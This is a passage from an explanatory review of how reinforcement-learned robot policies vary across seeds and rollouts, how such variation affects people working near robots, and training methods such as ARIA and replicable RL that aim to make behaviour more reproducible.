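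Gross and colleagues attribute the divergence to the policies' internal structure. They had chosen the five because their networks weighted the inputs differently. Some of the 82 networks depended more on the fuel level than on either of the taxi's coordinates, while others depended more on one of the coordinates than on fuel. However, the study had no comparison group of policies that weight their inputs in the same order. Such policies might have diverged just as much, in which case the weights would not help predict which policy copes with a longer shift.

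A majority vote among the five policies did as well as the best single policy up to seven jobs but always failed at eight, where policy 2 still had some chance. Gross and colleagues also considered a taxi that may take any action that at least one of the five policies would take. With the right choices, this taxi always finishes all ten jobs. Restricting the actions this way narrows the search but does not yet produce a better driver, because someone would still have to find out which policy to follow at each moment.

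### Commands at the limit

Return also doesn't determine how hard a policy drives the motors. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a PPO policy that walked with a high return in a simulated task with 80 leg muscles, but 89% of its muscle commands were within 5% of fully off or fully on.

Such a policy outputs an average command and a standard deviation for each muscle, then samples a command and fits it into the allowed range. To find out whether the averages or the random sampling caused the extreme commands, the experimenters set the standard deviation to zero on the same states. Even then, 84% of the commands were near a limit, so most of the extreme behaviour came from the averages.

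They traced much of this to whether the program measures a policy's entropy, or randomness, before or after fitting the command into its range. PPO often gives a bonus for entropy to keep the policy exploring. The bonus only raises the standard deviation if entropy is measured before fitting, but it also pulls the average command towards the middle if entropy is measured after, because a command pressed against a limit has little room to vary. In versions that squeezed commands smoothly into the range, 71% of commands were near a limit with the bonus measured before fitting, 30% without a bonus and 19% with the bonus measured after, over three seeds each.

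He and colleagues conclude that return alone does not characterise a policy's action geometry, their term for where its commands lie within the limits. In their most closely matched pair of policies, two training objectives led to almost the same distribution of average commands on a task in which a simulated dog has to stand up. The standard deviations of the commands differed by a factor of about 1.8, and the returns differed by 129 points out of a maximum of 1,000. This pair shows that similar average commands can come with unequal returns. To show that equal returns come with different commands, one would have to match policies on return. All of these comparisons are between training objectives, so they are evidence about what might happen when an engineer changes the recipe rather than the seed.

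### Two ways to turn a peg

Seeds did make a difference in a study of assembly tasks. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated arms to insert a peg into a hole, screw on a table leg and push a drawer into a dresser. Each practice attempt started at a random stage of the task, with the arm reaching for the object, touching it, already holding it or about to insert it. All the tasks used the same general reward, which was mainly for success, with small amounts for being near the object and near the goal. The reward did not prescribe a technique.

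Different seeds produced different behaviour. Some policies learned to turn the peg round by dropping it above the hole and catching it in a better grip. This works in simulation but depends on precise timing and an accurate gripper, and it tends to fail on the physical robot. Other seeds produced policies that transferred more reliably.

It is hard to say how closely these policies matched in simulation. Yin and colleagues report a success rate of about 95% for the peg task, but they don't give rates for individual seeds or say how many seeds they trained. I count this as good evidence that retraining can change the technique, but weak evidence that it does so at the same return.

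To deal with this problem, they train several policies from different seeds, add random noise to each policy's actions in simulation, and keep the one that succeeds most often. The noise imitates the errors of a real arm, and it should hurt a policy that depends on catching a falling peg more than one that keeps hold of it. They report that success under noise correlates well with success on the physical robot, but give no number for the correlation.

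Selecting among trained policies takes a lot of computing time, since training one peg policy took about eight hours on four graphics processors, followed by eight hours of fine-tuning on one. Selection also does not make training less variable, whereas the behaviour-consistent reinforcement learning of Hussing and colleagues aims to make policies from separate runs behave alike. If the engineer retrains, the juggling may return, and selection would not rule out a policy that juggled reliably enough.

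A selected policy can also act differently from one attempt to the next. Yin and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the simulated policy from camera images, then used it to control a physical arm. The arm inserted the peg in 35 of 41 attempts. It succeeded on the first try in 9 of these and had to regrasp or reinsert the peg in the other 26.

### Four seeds on a real arm

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) gives the clearest numbers on how policies trained with different seeds differ on hardware. Its 930 rollouts are a subset of the 1,340 that Cowling reported in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, so it does not independently confirm the ball-and-basket results. It adds a comparison between the robot's behaviour and each policy's error on 25 demonstrations that no policy had trained on.

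Four SmolVLA policies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same 200 demonstrations. Their errors on demonstrations not used in training differed by about 1%. Each policy had ten attempts on the robot. The arm started moving in 2 attempts with one policy, and in 3, 6 and 10 with the others.

If all four policies were equally likely to start, counts this uneven would occur less than once in 500 tests. That evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because 200 demonstrations is one of five data sizes. Across all five, Cowling finds that SmolVLA seeds differed on the robot by more than chance would explain, mostly in how often the arm started, but the evidence is modest (p = 0.04). The differences between ACT seeds were within chance (p = 0.11), even though their errors on unseen demonstrations varied more than SmolVLA's, by 4 to 7%.

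That error could not have revealed the problem with starting. The operator eventually moves the arm in every demonstration, so the test data contain no example of an arm that never moves. During the idle seconds at the beginning, the correct action is to hold still, so a policy that never starts gets those frames right.

These four policies also differed in how well they performed. Together they succeeded 15 times. The policy that started twice can have succeeded at most twice, and the policy that always started must have succeeded at least four times, because the other three started only 11 times in total. The policies had the same data, training recipe and error on unseen demonstrations, but the large difference in their behaviour also showed in the number of balls in the basket.

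Success rates on this arm would be a poor way to match policies, because Cowling found that two tests of the same checkpoint differed by 2 successes in 10 on average. Test conditions could also account for some of the variation between seeds. Cowling describes two diffusion policies that started in 2 of 20 attempts, while retrained versions that used a running average of the network's weights started in 12 of 20. The cause may have been the averaging, the retraining alone, or testing on different days. A similar doubt applies to the four SmolVLA policies, since nobody tested any of them twice in the same light. However, brighter light made little difference to SmolVLA, and a gap between 2 starts and 10 is probably too large to be explained by conditions in the room. An experimenter could settle this easily by having the four policies take turns at each ball placement, so that all of them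 face the same light and the same ball.

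## Why does unpredictable variation matter to people who share a space with a robot?

Someone who works near a robot, like the cook in the kitchen example, predicts its path from what it has done before and plans accordingly. How much a wrong prediction matters depends mainly on whether the person is watching the robot and whether anything else, such as an automatic stop, protects them.

### A habit formed over ten passes

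Suppose a person at the table sometimes needs the space on the right, and the cup robot goes right with probability p. Looking up first takes the person 2 seconds. If they step into the robot's way, they lose 30 seconds recovering from the fright and dealing with the spilled cup. Looking up is worthwhile if 30p is more than 2. If p is 0.001, the expected loss from not looking is 0.03 seconds, and the person can ignore the robot. If p is 0.1, the expected loss is 3 seconds, so they should look up every time, even though the robot goes left nine times out of ten, just as they would for a robot that flips a coin.

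The person doesn't know p, though, and has to estimate it from the passes they have seen. Suppose they look up until the robot has gone left ten times in a row, then rely on it going left until it goes right. The robot surprises them whenever it goes right after at least ten left passes in a row, which has probability p(1 − p)¹⁰ on any given pass.

| Share of passes on the right | Average number of passes between surprises |
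|---|---|
| 50% | 2,048 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 111 |
| 0.1% | 1,010 |

The coin-flip robot almost never goes left ten times in a row, so the person keeps looking. The robot that changes sides one time in ten keeps to one side long enough for the person to form a habit, and then changes. A robot that changes sides once in 11 passes would surprise this person most often. Somebody who waits for 100 identical passes before relying on the robot has to keep looking up for much longer, but is surprised less often. The worst robot for them changes sides about once in 101 passes, and it surprises them only once in about 273 passes.

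Real people don't count passes this way, and a surprise does harm only if the person is in the robot's path. Still, the example shows that occasional departures from a regular pattern can surprise people more often than constant variation does, so the average amount of variation is a poor guide to the trouble it causes.

A retrained policy that always passes on the other side surprises the person only once, and the engineer can warn them about the update. A policy that switches sides unpredictably on one pass in ten can keep surprising them, because nobody can tell them which pass it will be.

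Experiments on pairs of people support the idea that a partner's predictability affects how quickly someone can act. *The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action* (2017) concludes that being predictable is an important strategy for timing actions in cooperation, and that being unpredictable is important in competition. The effect was similar when the experimenters replaced one of the two people with a schematic drawing of a hand, so it didn't depend on subtle signals from a human body. This makes it more plausible that a robot's predictability has a similar effect.

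### Predictable motion and legible motion

A person can also anticipate a robot's path by watching how it starts to move. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that help with this. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. The paper models observers as expecting a robot to reach its goal efficiently, and its experiments support the models' prediction that the two properties can conflict.

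We can see the conflict by applying a model of this kind to a robot hand that reaches for one of two cups. The cups are 60 centimetres in front of the hand and 40 centimetres apart, one on each side of the centre line. The robot wants the right-hand cup. Let the cost be the length of the path, and suppose that every extra 10 centimetres makes a path less likely, in the observer's eyes, by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If both cups seem equally likely at the start, the observer's probability for the right-hand cup is

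P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d_left − d_right)/10))

where d_left and d_right are the distances in centimetres from the hand's current position to each cup. The distance already covered doesn't appear, because it is the same whichever cup the robot wants.

The table compares three paths at the moment when the hand has moved 20 centimetres forward:

| Path to the right-hand cup | Total length | Observer's probability for that cup |
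|---|---|---|
| Straight | 63 cm | 64% |
| Via a point 20 cm to the right | 68 cm | 84% |
| Via a point 60 cm to the right | 120 cm | 96% |

The straight path is the most predictable because an observer who knew the goal would expect it. The second path is 5 centimetres longer but more legible because it reveals the goal sooner.

The third path is the most legible according to the formula, but people may well find it baffling. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a path could depart from the expected one and tested the results on novices. Optimising for legibility made the robot's goal significantly easier to infer within the limit, but beyond it the path became confusing and observers were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent. The formula doesn't account for this because it allows for only two goals. Someone who sees the hand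 go 60 centimetres to the side may conclude that it is reaching for something else.

Predictability and legibility are both different from reproducibility. If a robot takes the same strange detour every day, a visitor will find the detour unpredictable, but a colleague who has seen it fifty times will expect it. A robot that passes the table on a random side each trip can still be legible if it turns early enough. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot that turns towards one side 2 metres before the table gives anyone watching 4 seconds to react. Unlike legibility, reproducibility also helps people who aren't watching the robot.

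For people who work closely with a robot and already watch it, legibility may matter more than predictability. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues tested how a robot's motion affects physical collaboration in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), using objective measures and people's opinions. Their results suggest that legible motion makes collaboration more fluent.

### An arm that comes closer on some passes than on others

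*Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios* (Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of variation, an experiment with a real robot arm. Participants sat at a table and slid a stylus 15 centimetres forward to a line once per second, in time with beeps. They could aim for any point on the line. Meanwhile, the arm moved a padded stick back and forth from the left, towards the straight path the participant's hand would have taken without the robot.

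The experimenters wanted to know which feature of the robot's motion makes people uncomfortable, so they designed three patterns that would separate the possible explanations. In all three, the stick moved within the same 14-centimetre range and had the same top speed. The difference was in how close it came on each pass:

| Pattern | Closest approach on each pass | Average closest approach | Average swerve by participants |
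|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | always 0 mm | 0 mm | 41.5 mm |
| Slightly varied | 0 to 40 mm | 13 mm | 53.5 mm |
| Strongly varied | 0 to 80 mm | 26 mm | 59.5 mm |

Participants swerved most from the robot whose approach varied most, 18 millimetres (44%) more than from the repeated pattern. If they had mainly disliked having the robot close or moving at high average speed, they would have swerved most from the repeated pattern, which came closer on average and covered more distance at top speed. If only the range had mattered, all three patterns would have had the same effect.

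In robot-policy terms, the closest approach is a behaviour descriptor with one number per rollout. Its spread between rollouts predicted how far people kept away, while predictions from its average would have been the opposite of what people did. The most varied pattern had the largest average distance, so an experimenter who reported only the average would have rated it the most considerate.

The result is based on 18 people, after the experimenters excluded three of the 21 participants. The difference between the repeated and the strongly varied pattern was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple comparisons). Recalculating the overall test from the reported statistics gives p of about 0.03 rather than the paper's 0.02, which doesn't change the conclusion.

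It is less clear that the swerve measures discomfort. Participants rated their anxiety, happiness and feeling of control after each session, and none of these ratings differed significantly between patterns, though anxiety was somewhat lower for the repeated pattern (p = 0.06). Across sessions, people who reported more anxiety tended to swerve further, but the correlation was only 0.24, so anxiety accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far people swerved. Recordings of muscle activity and blood flow showed no clear trend.

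A simpler interpretation is that people leave more room when they can't tell where the robot will stop. They needn't feel anything in particular to do this, but it is still a disadvantage because the hand has to take a longer route. The varied patterns also changed where the stick turned round at the far end, so the stick probably reached the participant at less regular times. We can't separate the effects of distance and timing in this experiment.

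Practice made no visible difference. After the first ten passes, participants swerved by about the same amount for the remaining ninety. But each pattern lasted less than two minutes, which is hardly long enough to show how people would react after a month beside the same robot.

### Surprise, trust and speed

A recent virtual-reality study provides similar evidence for a mobile robot that has to avoid a pedestrian. Toyohashi University of Technology's (2026) announcement of the work by Matsubara, Tamura and others reports that unpredictable movements were unpleasant and put people in a more aroused state. The experiment used a plain virtual space with one robot, and the researchers plan to test corners, narrower passages and several robots or pedestrians at once.

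*Integrating Perceptions* (2025) found that participants who had close contact with a robot tended to feel safer if they rated it as more predictable, calmer and more comfortable. These are correlations, so it could also be that people who already feel safe rate the robot more favourably. Perceived safety stayed about the same over repeated encounters with the robot.

Other experiments vary the robot's speed or the shape of its path rather than how closely it repeats that path. In Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026), *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, 56 people walked through a virtual warehouse, took a box from a shelf and put it on a mobile robot that had driven to the same spot. Each person did this 18 times, with three robot heights, three speeds and two layouts, one with a straight route and one with a route that curved round the end of a shelf.

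At speeds of 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second, the shape of the path made no significant difference to surprise or fear. At 1.5 metres per second, it did:

| Measure | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at 1.5 m/s (scale of 1 to 6) | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| Fear at 1.5 m/s (scale of 1 to 6) | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| Trust, all speeds (0 to 100) | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| Mental workload, all speeds (0 to 100) | 38.0 | 43.2 |

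The effects were small, since the lowest point on the surprise and fear scales means "never". People in the curved layout also had to walk a curved route, which may explain some of the extra workload. Surprise fell and trust rose over the 18 trials, but fear didn't change. The robot's path was the same in every trial with a given layout and speed, so the study measured how people react to a path that is harder to read, but not how they react to one that changes from day to day.

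Speed and predictability are hard to separate, because a fast robot leaves people less time to work out where it is going. Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues suggest that this is why people dislike fast robots even when the movements are otherwise the same. In the virtual warehouse, the curve affected surprise only at the highest speed, which fits that idea. Koppenborg, Nickel and colleagues (2017) studied both factors in *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration*. Haney and colleagues list this work among several experiments in which faster motion had effects such as lower perceived safety, higher anxiety or more workload. They also cite other studies suggesting that perceived predictability may matter more than speed, but describe the findings as somewhat inconsistent.

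People's questionnaire answers don't always match their behaviour. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), another virtual-reality experiment with 56 people, faster arm movements raised surprise and fear but had less effect on what participants did and how well they did it. When the real arm varied its approach, however, people's movements changed clearly while their ratings barely did. An experimenter who uses only one kind of measure could therefore miss the effect of an erratic robot.

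None of these studies tested the full kitchen example, in which a person builds a habit over weeks and the robot then disrupts it. The warehouse participants spent about 90 minutes in the laboratory, including paperwork. The claim about habits has the least experimental support of any part of the argument, though most people will recognise it from sharing a kitchen with another person.

### When variation helps

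Repeating the same movement all day can strain a person who works with a robot. *Imposing Motion Variability for Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration* reports that deliberately adding variation to a repetitive task shared with a robot measurably improved ergonomics. If a robot always hands over a part at the same height, the worker must repeat the same posture hundreds of times. Varying the height a little would spread the load across different muscles.

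This kind of variation can be predictable. The robot could change the handover height every twenty parts and show the next height on a display, so the worker always knows where to reach. The benefit comes from the change in posture, and there is no obvious reason for surprise to add to it.

A robot can also repeat a path too rigidly when a person is helping to steer it. Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026), in *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*, asked people to push a powered wheelchair from a doorway to a neighbouring room. Each person made 15 trips without help, and the experimenters averaged the forward trips to get that person's natural path. The wheelchair then helped to steer along this path in two ways.

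In both, the wheelchair looked a short distance ahead along the average path and measured the angle between its own heading and that point. It then added a turning command

u = λ · γ · e

where e is the angle, γ sets the strength of the help, and λ depends on how far along the path the wheelchair is. In the first version, λ was always 1, so the wheelchair corrected the person all the way. In the second, λ was 1 near the doorway and the destination but fell to 0 halfway between them, where the exact route didn't matter. The person always controlled the forward speed.

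Participants felt significantly more in control with the second version, and the two versions did about equally well at the parts of the task that needed precision. Kille and colleagues preserved the person's own variation, so the experiment doesn't show that people like an erratic robot. In both versions, the wheelchair followed a fixed rule that always added the same turning command at a given position and heading, even though the resulting path differed from trip to trip.

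A robot's path can vary because the robot responds consistently to what a person does, or because its policy draws different random numbers. The person can learn and use only the first kind of variation. Measuring path variation alone doesn't distinguish the two, so an experimenter who tests a shared-control robot should compare its responses to the same human input as well as its paths.

Kille and colleagues also observe that when people repeat a movement, they are most consistent at the points that matter for the task, such as a doorway, and vary more in between. A robot that shares a room with people might usefully do the same, while also being consistent at the points where it might meet somebody.

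### Late on the same path, or on a different one

A small change in timing usually bothers people less than a change of route. If the cup robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and reaches the table 0.3 seconds late, it is 15 centimetres behind its usual position. This doesn't affect someone who keeps off its usual left-hand route. If the robot takes the right-hand route instead, it enters space that person thought was free, even if it arrives on time.

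Timing matters more when a person and a robot take turns in the same spot. Suppose an arm sweeps across a workbench, leaves the middle free for 2.5 seconds on average, and then returns. A worker reaches in as soon as the arm has left and needs 1.2 seconds to take a part. The arm would have to come back at least 1.3 seconds early to meet the worker's hand. If the free time follows a normal distribution, the probability of this depends on its standard deviation:

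| Standard deviation of the free time | Chance that the arm returns too early |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | practically zero |
| 0.5 s | about 1 in 215 |
| 1.0 s | about 1 in 10 |

The same arm can therefore seem regular to one worker and dangerous to another who needs more time. A worker who takes 2 seconds has half a second to spare on average, so with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds the arm returns too early on about one reach in six.

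These examples need different measures. Dynamic time warping ignores speed, so it would detect the change of side but not the arm's early return. For the workbench, an experimenter should record when the arm enters and leaves the shared space in every rollout. The shortest time the space is free is more useful than the average, because a single early return can hurt a worker.

### A stop that needs no forecast

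So far, the person's safety has depended on guessing correctly. Industrial robots that work near people usually have safeguards that don't rely on this. One of them is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops if somebody comes too close. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots from 2016, sets out how to calculate the distance, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has taken over its approach. If speeds are constant until braking starts, the required distance is

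S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + B + C + Z

The first term is how far the person can walk towards the robot at speed v_h before the robot has stopped. T_r is the time the system needs to detect the person and start braking, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. The robot moves at speed v_r until it starts to brake and covers a further distance B while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the point where the sensors detect it. Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

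If nobody measures the person's speed, the specification sets a default of 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. We choose plausible values for the rest: a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, 0.3 seconds for the robot to brake from 1 metre per second to a standstill, and 0.27 metres for C and Z together.

| Robot speed | Person covers | Robot covers | Allowances | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
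| 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.27 m | 1.16 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.27 m | 0.76 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.27 m | 0.58 m |

The formula is based on the worst case, in which the person and the robot head straight for each other until the robot stops, so it does not use the robot's future path. At a given speed, a policy that always goes left therefore needs the same distance as one that picks left or right at random, and the stop protects people equally well from both.

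The stop is reliable only if the sensors detect the person, the brakes work as well as they did when the engineer measured them, and the learned policy can't exceed the speed used in the calculation. If the policy can speed up during the reaction time, the engineer has to use the highest speed it could reach before braking begins. The braking must therefore be highly reproducible even if the route isn't, which is a good reason to keep braking outside the learned policy.

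With this protection, variation slows the robot's work instead of causing collisions. Suppose a person has moved their chair to the right of the table because the robot usually goes left. If the robot goes right on ten of its hundred daily trips, it will stop or slow down ten times a day. An engineer who sees those ten interruptions in the robot's log might blame the person for being in the way.

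Even with the stop, a sudden movement by the person can make a collision more likely or more forceful, according to Haney and colleagues. A startled person who jumps at 2.5 metres per second covers 1 metre in the 0.4 seconds before the faster robot stops, which is 36 centimetres more than the formula allows for. They might also jump away from one robot into the path of another. Stopping is harder for a humanoid because it may fall over if it loses power. The International Organization for Standardization is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep their balance.

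A robot can also keep the required distance while moving in ways that people find uncomfortable or hard to interpret. For this reason, *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) checked distances and also asked 111 people about their workload and their impression of the robot.

### Plans that rely on the robot repeating itself

Keeping people more than a metre away from a robot takes up a lot of floor space. An engineer could save space by relying on the robot's past behaviour, but the layout is then safe only if that behaviour continues. Suppose the cup robot has always gone left, so the engineer puts a workbench half a metre from the right-hand route and lets the robot run at full speed. If the robot then goes right on one trip in ten, it passes the bench at less than half the required distance on those trips.

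Testing can support the forecast only up to a point. If the robot goes left in all of 299 test rollouts, the 95% upper limit on how often it goes right is still about 1%, or one unexpected pass a day at a hundred trips per day. To lower that limit to one trip in 100,000, the engineer would need about 300,000 rollouts, all going left. The results would apply only to that checkpoint under the test conditions, so the engineer would have to repeat all the tests for a retrained policy.

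It is simpler to prevent the robot from going right at all, with a barrier or a separate controller that stops it at a boundary. The policy's variation then no longer matters on that side of the table. A scheduling program might still use the forecast for convenience, sending a person to the right-hand side because the robot will probably be on the left, as long as the barrier or controller still works when the forecast is wrong.

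European law also treats learned systems differently when people's safety depends on them. The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, has special rules for systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and requires an outside body to assess them. These rules could cover a camera system that learned to recognise people and triggers the robot's stop, but probably not a policy that only decides how to carry a cup while a conventional system handles stopping.

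The regulation also prohibits the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. But both sides of the table can lie within that space, so a robot that picks a side at random could comply, and so could one that picks the same side for months and changes after an update. With either robot, the person at the table would still have to look up before stepping to the right.

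## Can robots be trained to behave more reproducibly, and what does it cost?

Several training methods make simulated robots behave more reproducibly, but they usually need many more rollouts and sometimes reduce return. Some make a single policy more consistent from rollout to rollout and others make policies from separate training runs behave more alike, but a method that does one doesn't necessarily do the other.

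### Landing in the same cell every time

Averaging over repeated rollouts gives MAP-Elites better estimates but not steadier policies. ARIA, the method that Grillotti and colleagues developed, changes the policies themselves. It takes any set of policies, such as a finished archive, and adjusts each one so that its descriptor falls in the same cell of the grid more often:

1. Run the policy many times, average its descriptors, and make the cell that contains the average the target.
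2. Make about 4,000 slightly altered copies of the policy and run each copy once.
3. Rank the copies. Every copy that landed in the target cell ranks above every copy that missed it. Among those in the cell, a higher return ranks higher. Among the rest, a shorter distance to the centre of the cell ranks higher.
4. Shift the policy's parameters towards those of the higher-ranked copies and go back to step 2, for up to 100 rounds.

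ARIA then fills each empty cell by copying a policy from a neighbouring cell and repeating steps 2 to 4 with the empty cell as the target.

Suppose the cup robot's policy goes left in 60% of rollouts and the target cell is the left side. Some altered copies go left 62% of the time and others 58%. We learn almost nothing about a single copy from one rollout, but among thousands of copies, the steadier ones land on the left slightly more often, which moves the parameters toward theirs. Luck mostly cancels out when the results are summed, whereas MAP-Elites can keep a policy because of one lucky rollout.

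Grillotti and colleagues tested ARIA on a simulated arm and two walking robots, using a grid of 1,024 cells for each. After they reran all the policies to correct the archives, ARIA's archives had at least 50% more filled cells than the archives it started from. The table gives two scores for the walking robots. The steadiness score adds up each stored policy's probability of landing in its own cell, and the return score adds up the policies' expected returns, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

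| Method | Four legs: steadiness | Four legs: return | Two legs: steadiness | Two legs: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 13 | 118 | 20 | 67 |
| Average of 32 rollouts | 33 | 307 | 124 | 169 |
| Average of 32 rollouts, with a penalty for spread | 61 | 283 | 175 | 186 |
| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | 454 | 766 | 562 | 81 |
| ARIA, starting from a PGA-MAP-Elites archive | 414 | 679 | 634 | 181 |

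On the four-legged robot, ARIA improved both scores, so making behaviour steadier did not lower return. But the archive had at least 800 filled cells, so the average policy still landed in its own cell in only about half of its rollouts.

On the two-legged robot, how much return ARIA gave up for steadier behaviour depended on the archive it started from. Starting from a plain MAP-Elites archive, it produced steady policies with less than half the total return of simple averaging. It did better starting from an archive built by PGA-MAP-Elites, which also improves policies by following gradients. Its total return was then about the same as that of the averaging method with a penalty, and its steadiness score was 3.6 times as high.

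The main drawback is the amount of computation required. ARIA needs about 410,000 rollouts to process one cell of the four-legged robot's grid, and about 430 million for the whole archive. If each rollout took eight seconds, as on the physical six-legged robot, a single cell would take 38 days of continuous walking.

ARIA also rewards only what the descriptor records, which for the four-legged robot was its final position. The cook in the kitchen would need a descriptor that includes the route.

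### How much speed is steadiness worth?

A robot that walks fast may also fall more often, and ARIA's ranking always puts landing in the cell first. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, let the user set the price instead. The user chooses two numbers, δ_r and δ_f, which mean that a gain of δ_r in reproducibility makes up for a loss of δ_f in return. Their experiments measure reproducibility as r, the standard deviation of the descriptor with a minus sign. One family of their algorithms then ranks policies by

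score = f + (δ_f / δ_r) · r

where f is the average return.

For example, suppose policy A walks at 1.0 metre per second and its final position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Policy B walks at 0.9 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the user would give up 0.05 metres per second to reduce the standard deviation by 0.1 metres, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. A then scores 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75 and B scores 0.9 − 0.10 = 0.80, so this user would prefer B. A user who would give up only 0.02 metres per second for the same reduction would prefer A.

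A second family of algorithms compares a new policy with the one already in the cell. A slower policy replaces the current one only if it is steadier by at least δ_r and slower by at most δ_f. Here B would fail despite its far smaller spread, because it is 0.1 metres per second slower and the limit is 0.05.

This rule can also cycle. Starting from A, it would accept a policy with a speed of 0.96 and a spread of 0.4, and then one with a speed of 0.92 and a spread of 0.3. A is now faster than the stored policy by more than 0.05, so the rule would accept A again. The weighted score can't cycle because it gives each policy a single number.

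A third algorithm keeps a range of policies in each cell, from fast but erratic to slow but consistent, so a user who can't decide in advance how much speed to give up for consistency can choose afterwards.

To check that the algorithms follow the stated preference, Flageat and colleagues built artificial tasks with known answers. In two of them, the highest returns come with low reproducibility. All five new algorithms reached those returns when the user's numbers made the extra return worth the lost reproducibility, and stopped at lower returns otherwise. Older algorithms gave the same result whatever the user's preference.

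On simulated robots, the new algorithms found steadier policies than MAP-Elites and plain averaging did. On the two-legged walker, they also built archives with a higher total return than earlier methods for noisy tasks, although they were designed only to follow a preference. An algorithm that ignored return found even steadier policies on the walker. To imitate a user's preference, the experimenters arbitrarily chose to accept a loss of 260 points of return for a reduction of 0.04 in the spread of foot contact. A real user might find it hard to judge whether that trade is fair.

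For the four-legged robot, demanding steadiness too early can hold back the search. Algorithms that ran every new policy 32 times before deciding whether to keep it got stuck with small archives. Flageat and colleagues suggest that reliable walkers are rare in this task and that the search can reach them only through policies that often fall over, which careful testing rejects. Algorithms that admitted new policies after a quick test and retested them later did better, although one of them solved the task only in some repeats.

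### Steady returns after the next update

Rewarding steadiness directly, as the R-ES variant of evolution strategies does, requires running every candidate many times. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) uses a signal that takes less computation. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from a state. *Moments Matter* has the critic predict the whole distribution of returns instead of a single value, then subtracts a penalty from the advantage estimates that guide training. One version penalises the distribution's skewness, or lopsidedness, and another penalises its kurtosis, or how heavy its tails are.

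Their measure of stability is unusual. They take one trained policy, apply a further training update based on a small random batch of data, and record the return of the updated policy. Repeating this from the same starting policy with many different batches gives a set of returns, and its standard deviation shows how much the next update depends on luck:

| Simulated robot | Ordinary PPO | With kurtosis penalty | Change |
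|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 105.5 | 77.1 | −27% |
| HalfCheetah | 264.6 | 413.2 | +56% |
| Hopper | 234.3 | 57.8 | −75% |
| Walker2D | 799.4 | 196.1 | −75% |

The penalty made things worse on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues think this is because the ordinary critic already tracked the variation in returns well there, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.20 to 0.50 on the other robots. These figures fit their hypothesis, but four robots are too few to establish it. An engineer would have to measure the correlation to know whether the penalty is likely to help.

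Kurtosis is also an odd thing to penalise if the aim is steady behaviour, because it describes the shape of a distribution and ignores its width. The breakfast robot that burns the eggs on 15% of mornings has returns with a kurtosis of about 4.8. If it burnt them on half of mornings, the kurtosis would be 1, the lowest possible value. The penalty alone would therefore favour the robot that burns the eggs more often, and only the rest of the training objective prevents this.

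The experiment measures neither kind of variation that matters to the person at the table. It records returns instead of movements, and it doesn't compare either rollouts of one checkpoint or policies from complete, separate training runs. The results are more relevant to an engineer deciding when to stop training, because a policy that loses hundreds of points after one unlucky update is a poor one to build on.

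### Asking for identical policies

The strictest way to make training runs agree is to require each one to produce the same policy. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2023) calls a training algorithm replicable if two runs output different policies with probability at most ρ, a small number that the user chooses. The two runs collect experience separately but use the same internal random numbers.

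Sharing random numbers helps because training runs can use them to round their estimates in the same way. Suppose two runs estimate the value of the same action as 0.503 and 0.498, and each rounds its estimate to the nearest point on a grid with a spacing of 0.1. The results differ only if a boundary between two grid points falls in the gap of 0.005 between the estimates. A fixed grid with a boundary at 0.5 would always separate them. If the runs use their shared random numbers to place the grid, a boundary falls in the gap with a probability of 0.005/0.1, or 5%. The drawback is that rounding can shift each estimate by up to 0.05.

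Two runs produce identical policies only if they agree everywhere, which takes many more samples. The floor of 100 cells with four moves in each has 400 values to estimate. To keep the total risk of a mismatch at 5%, each estimate can have a risk of only 0.0125%, so the two runs' estimates must be 400 times closer. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes 160,000 times as many samples. Eaton and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for their first algorithm, in which the extra sampling grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs.

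The first algorithm can sample any state and action at will. The second has to explore, and the bound on its total number of samples grows with the seventh power of the number of states, so doubling the size of the floor would multiply the main term by 128. In a small grid world, the algorithms needed far fewer samples than the theory requires.

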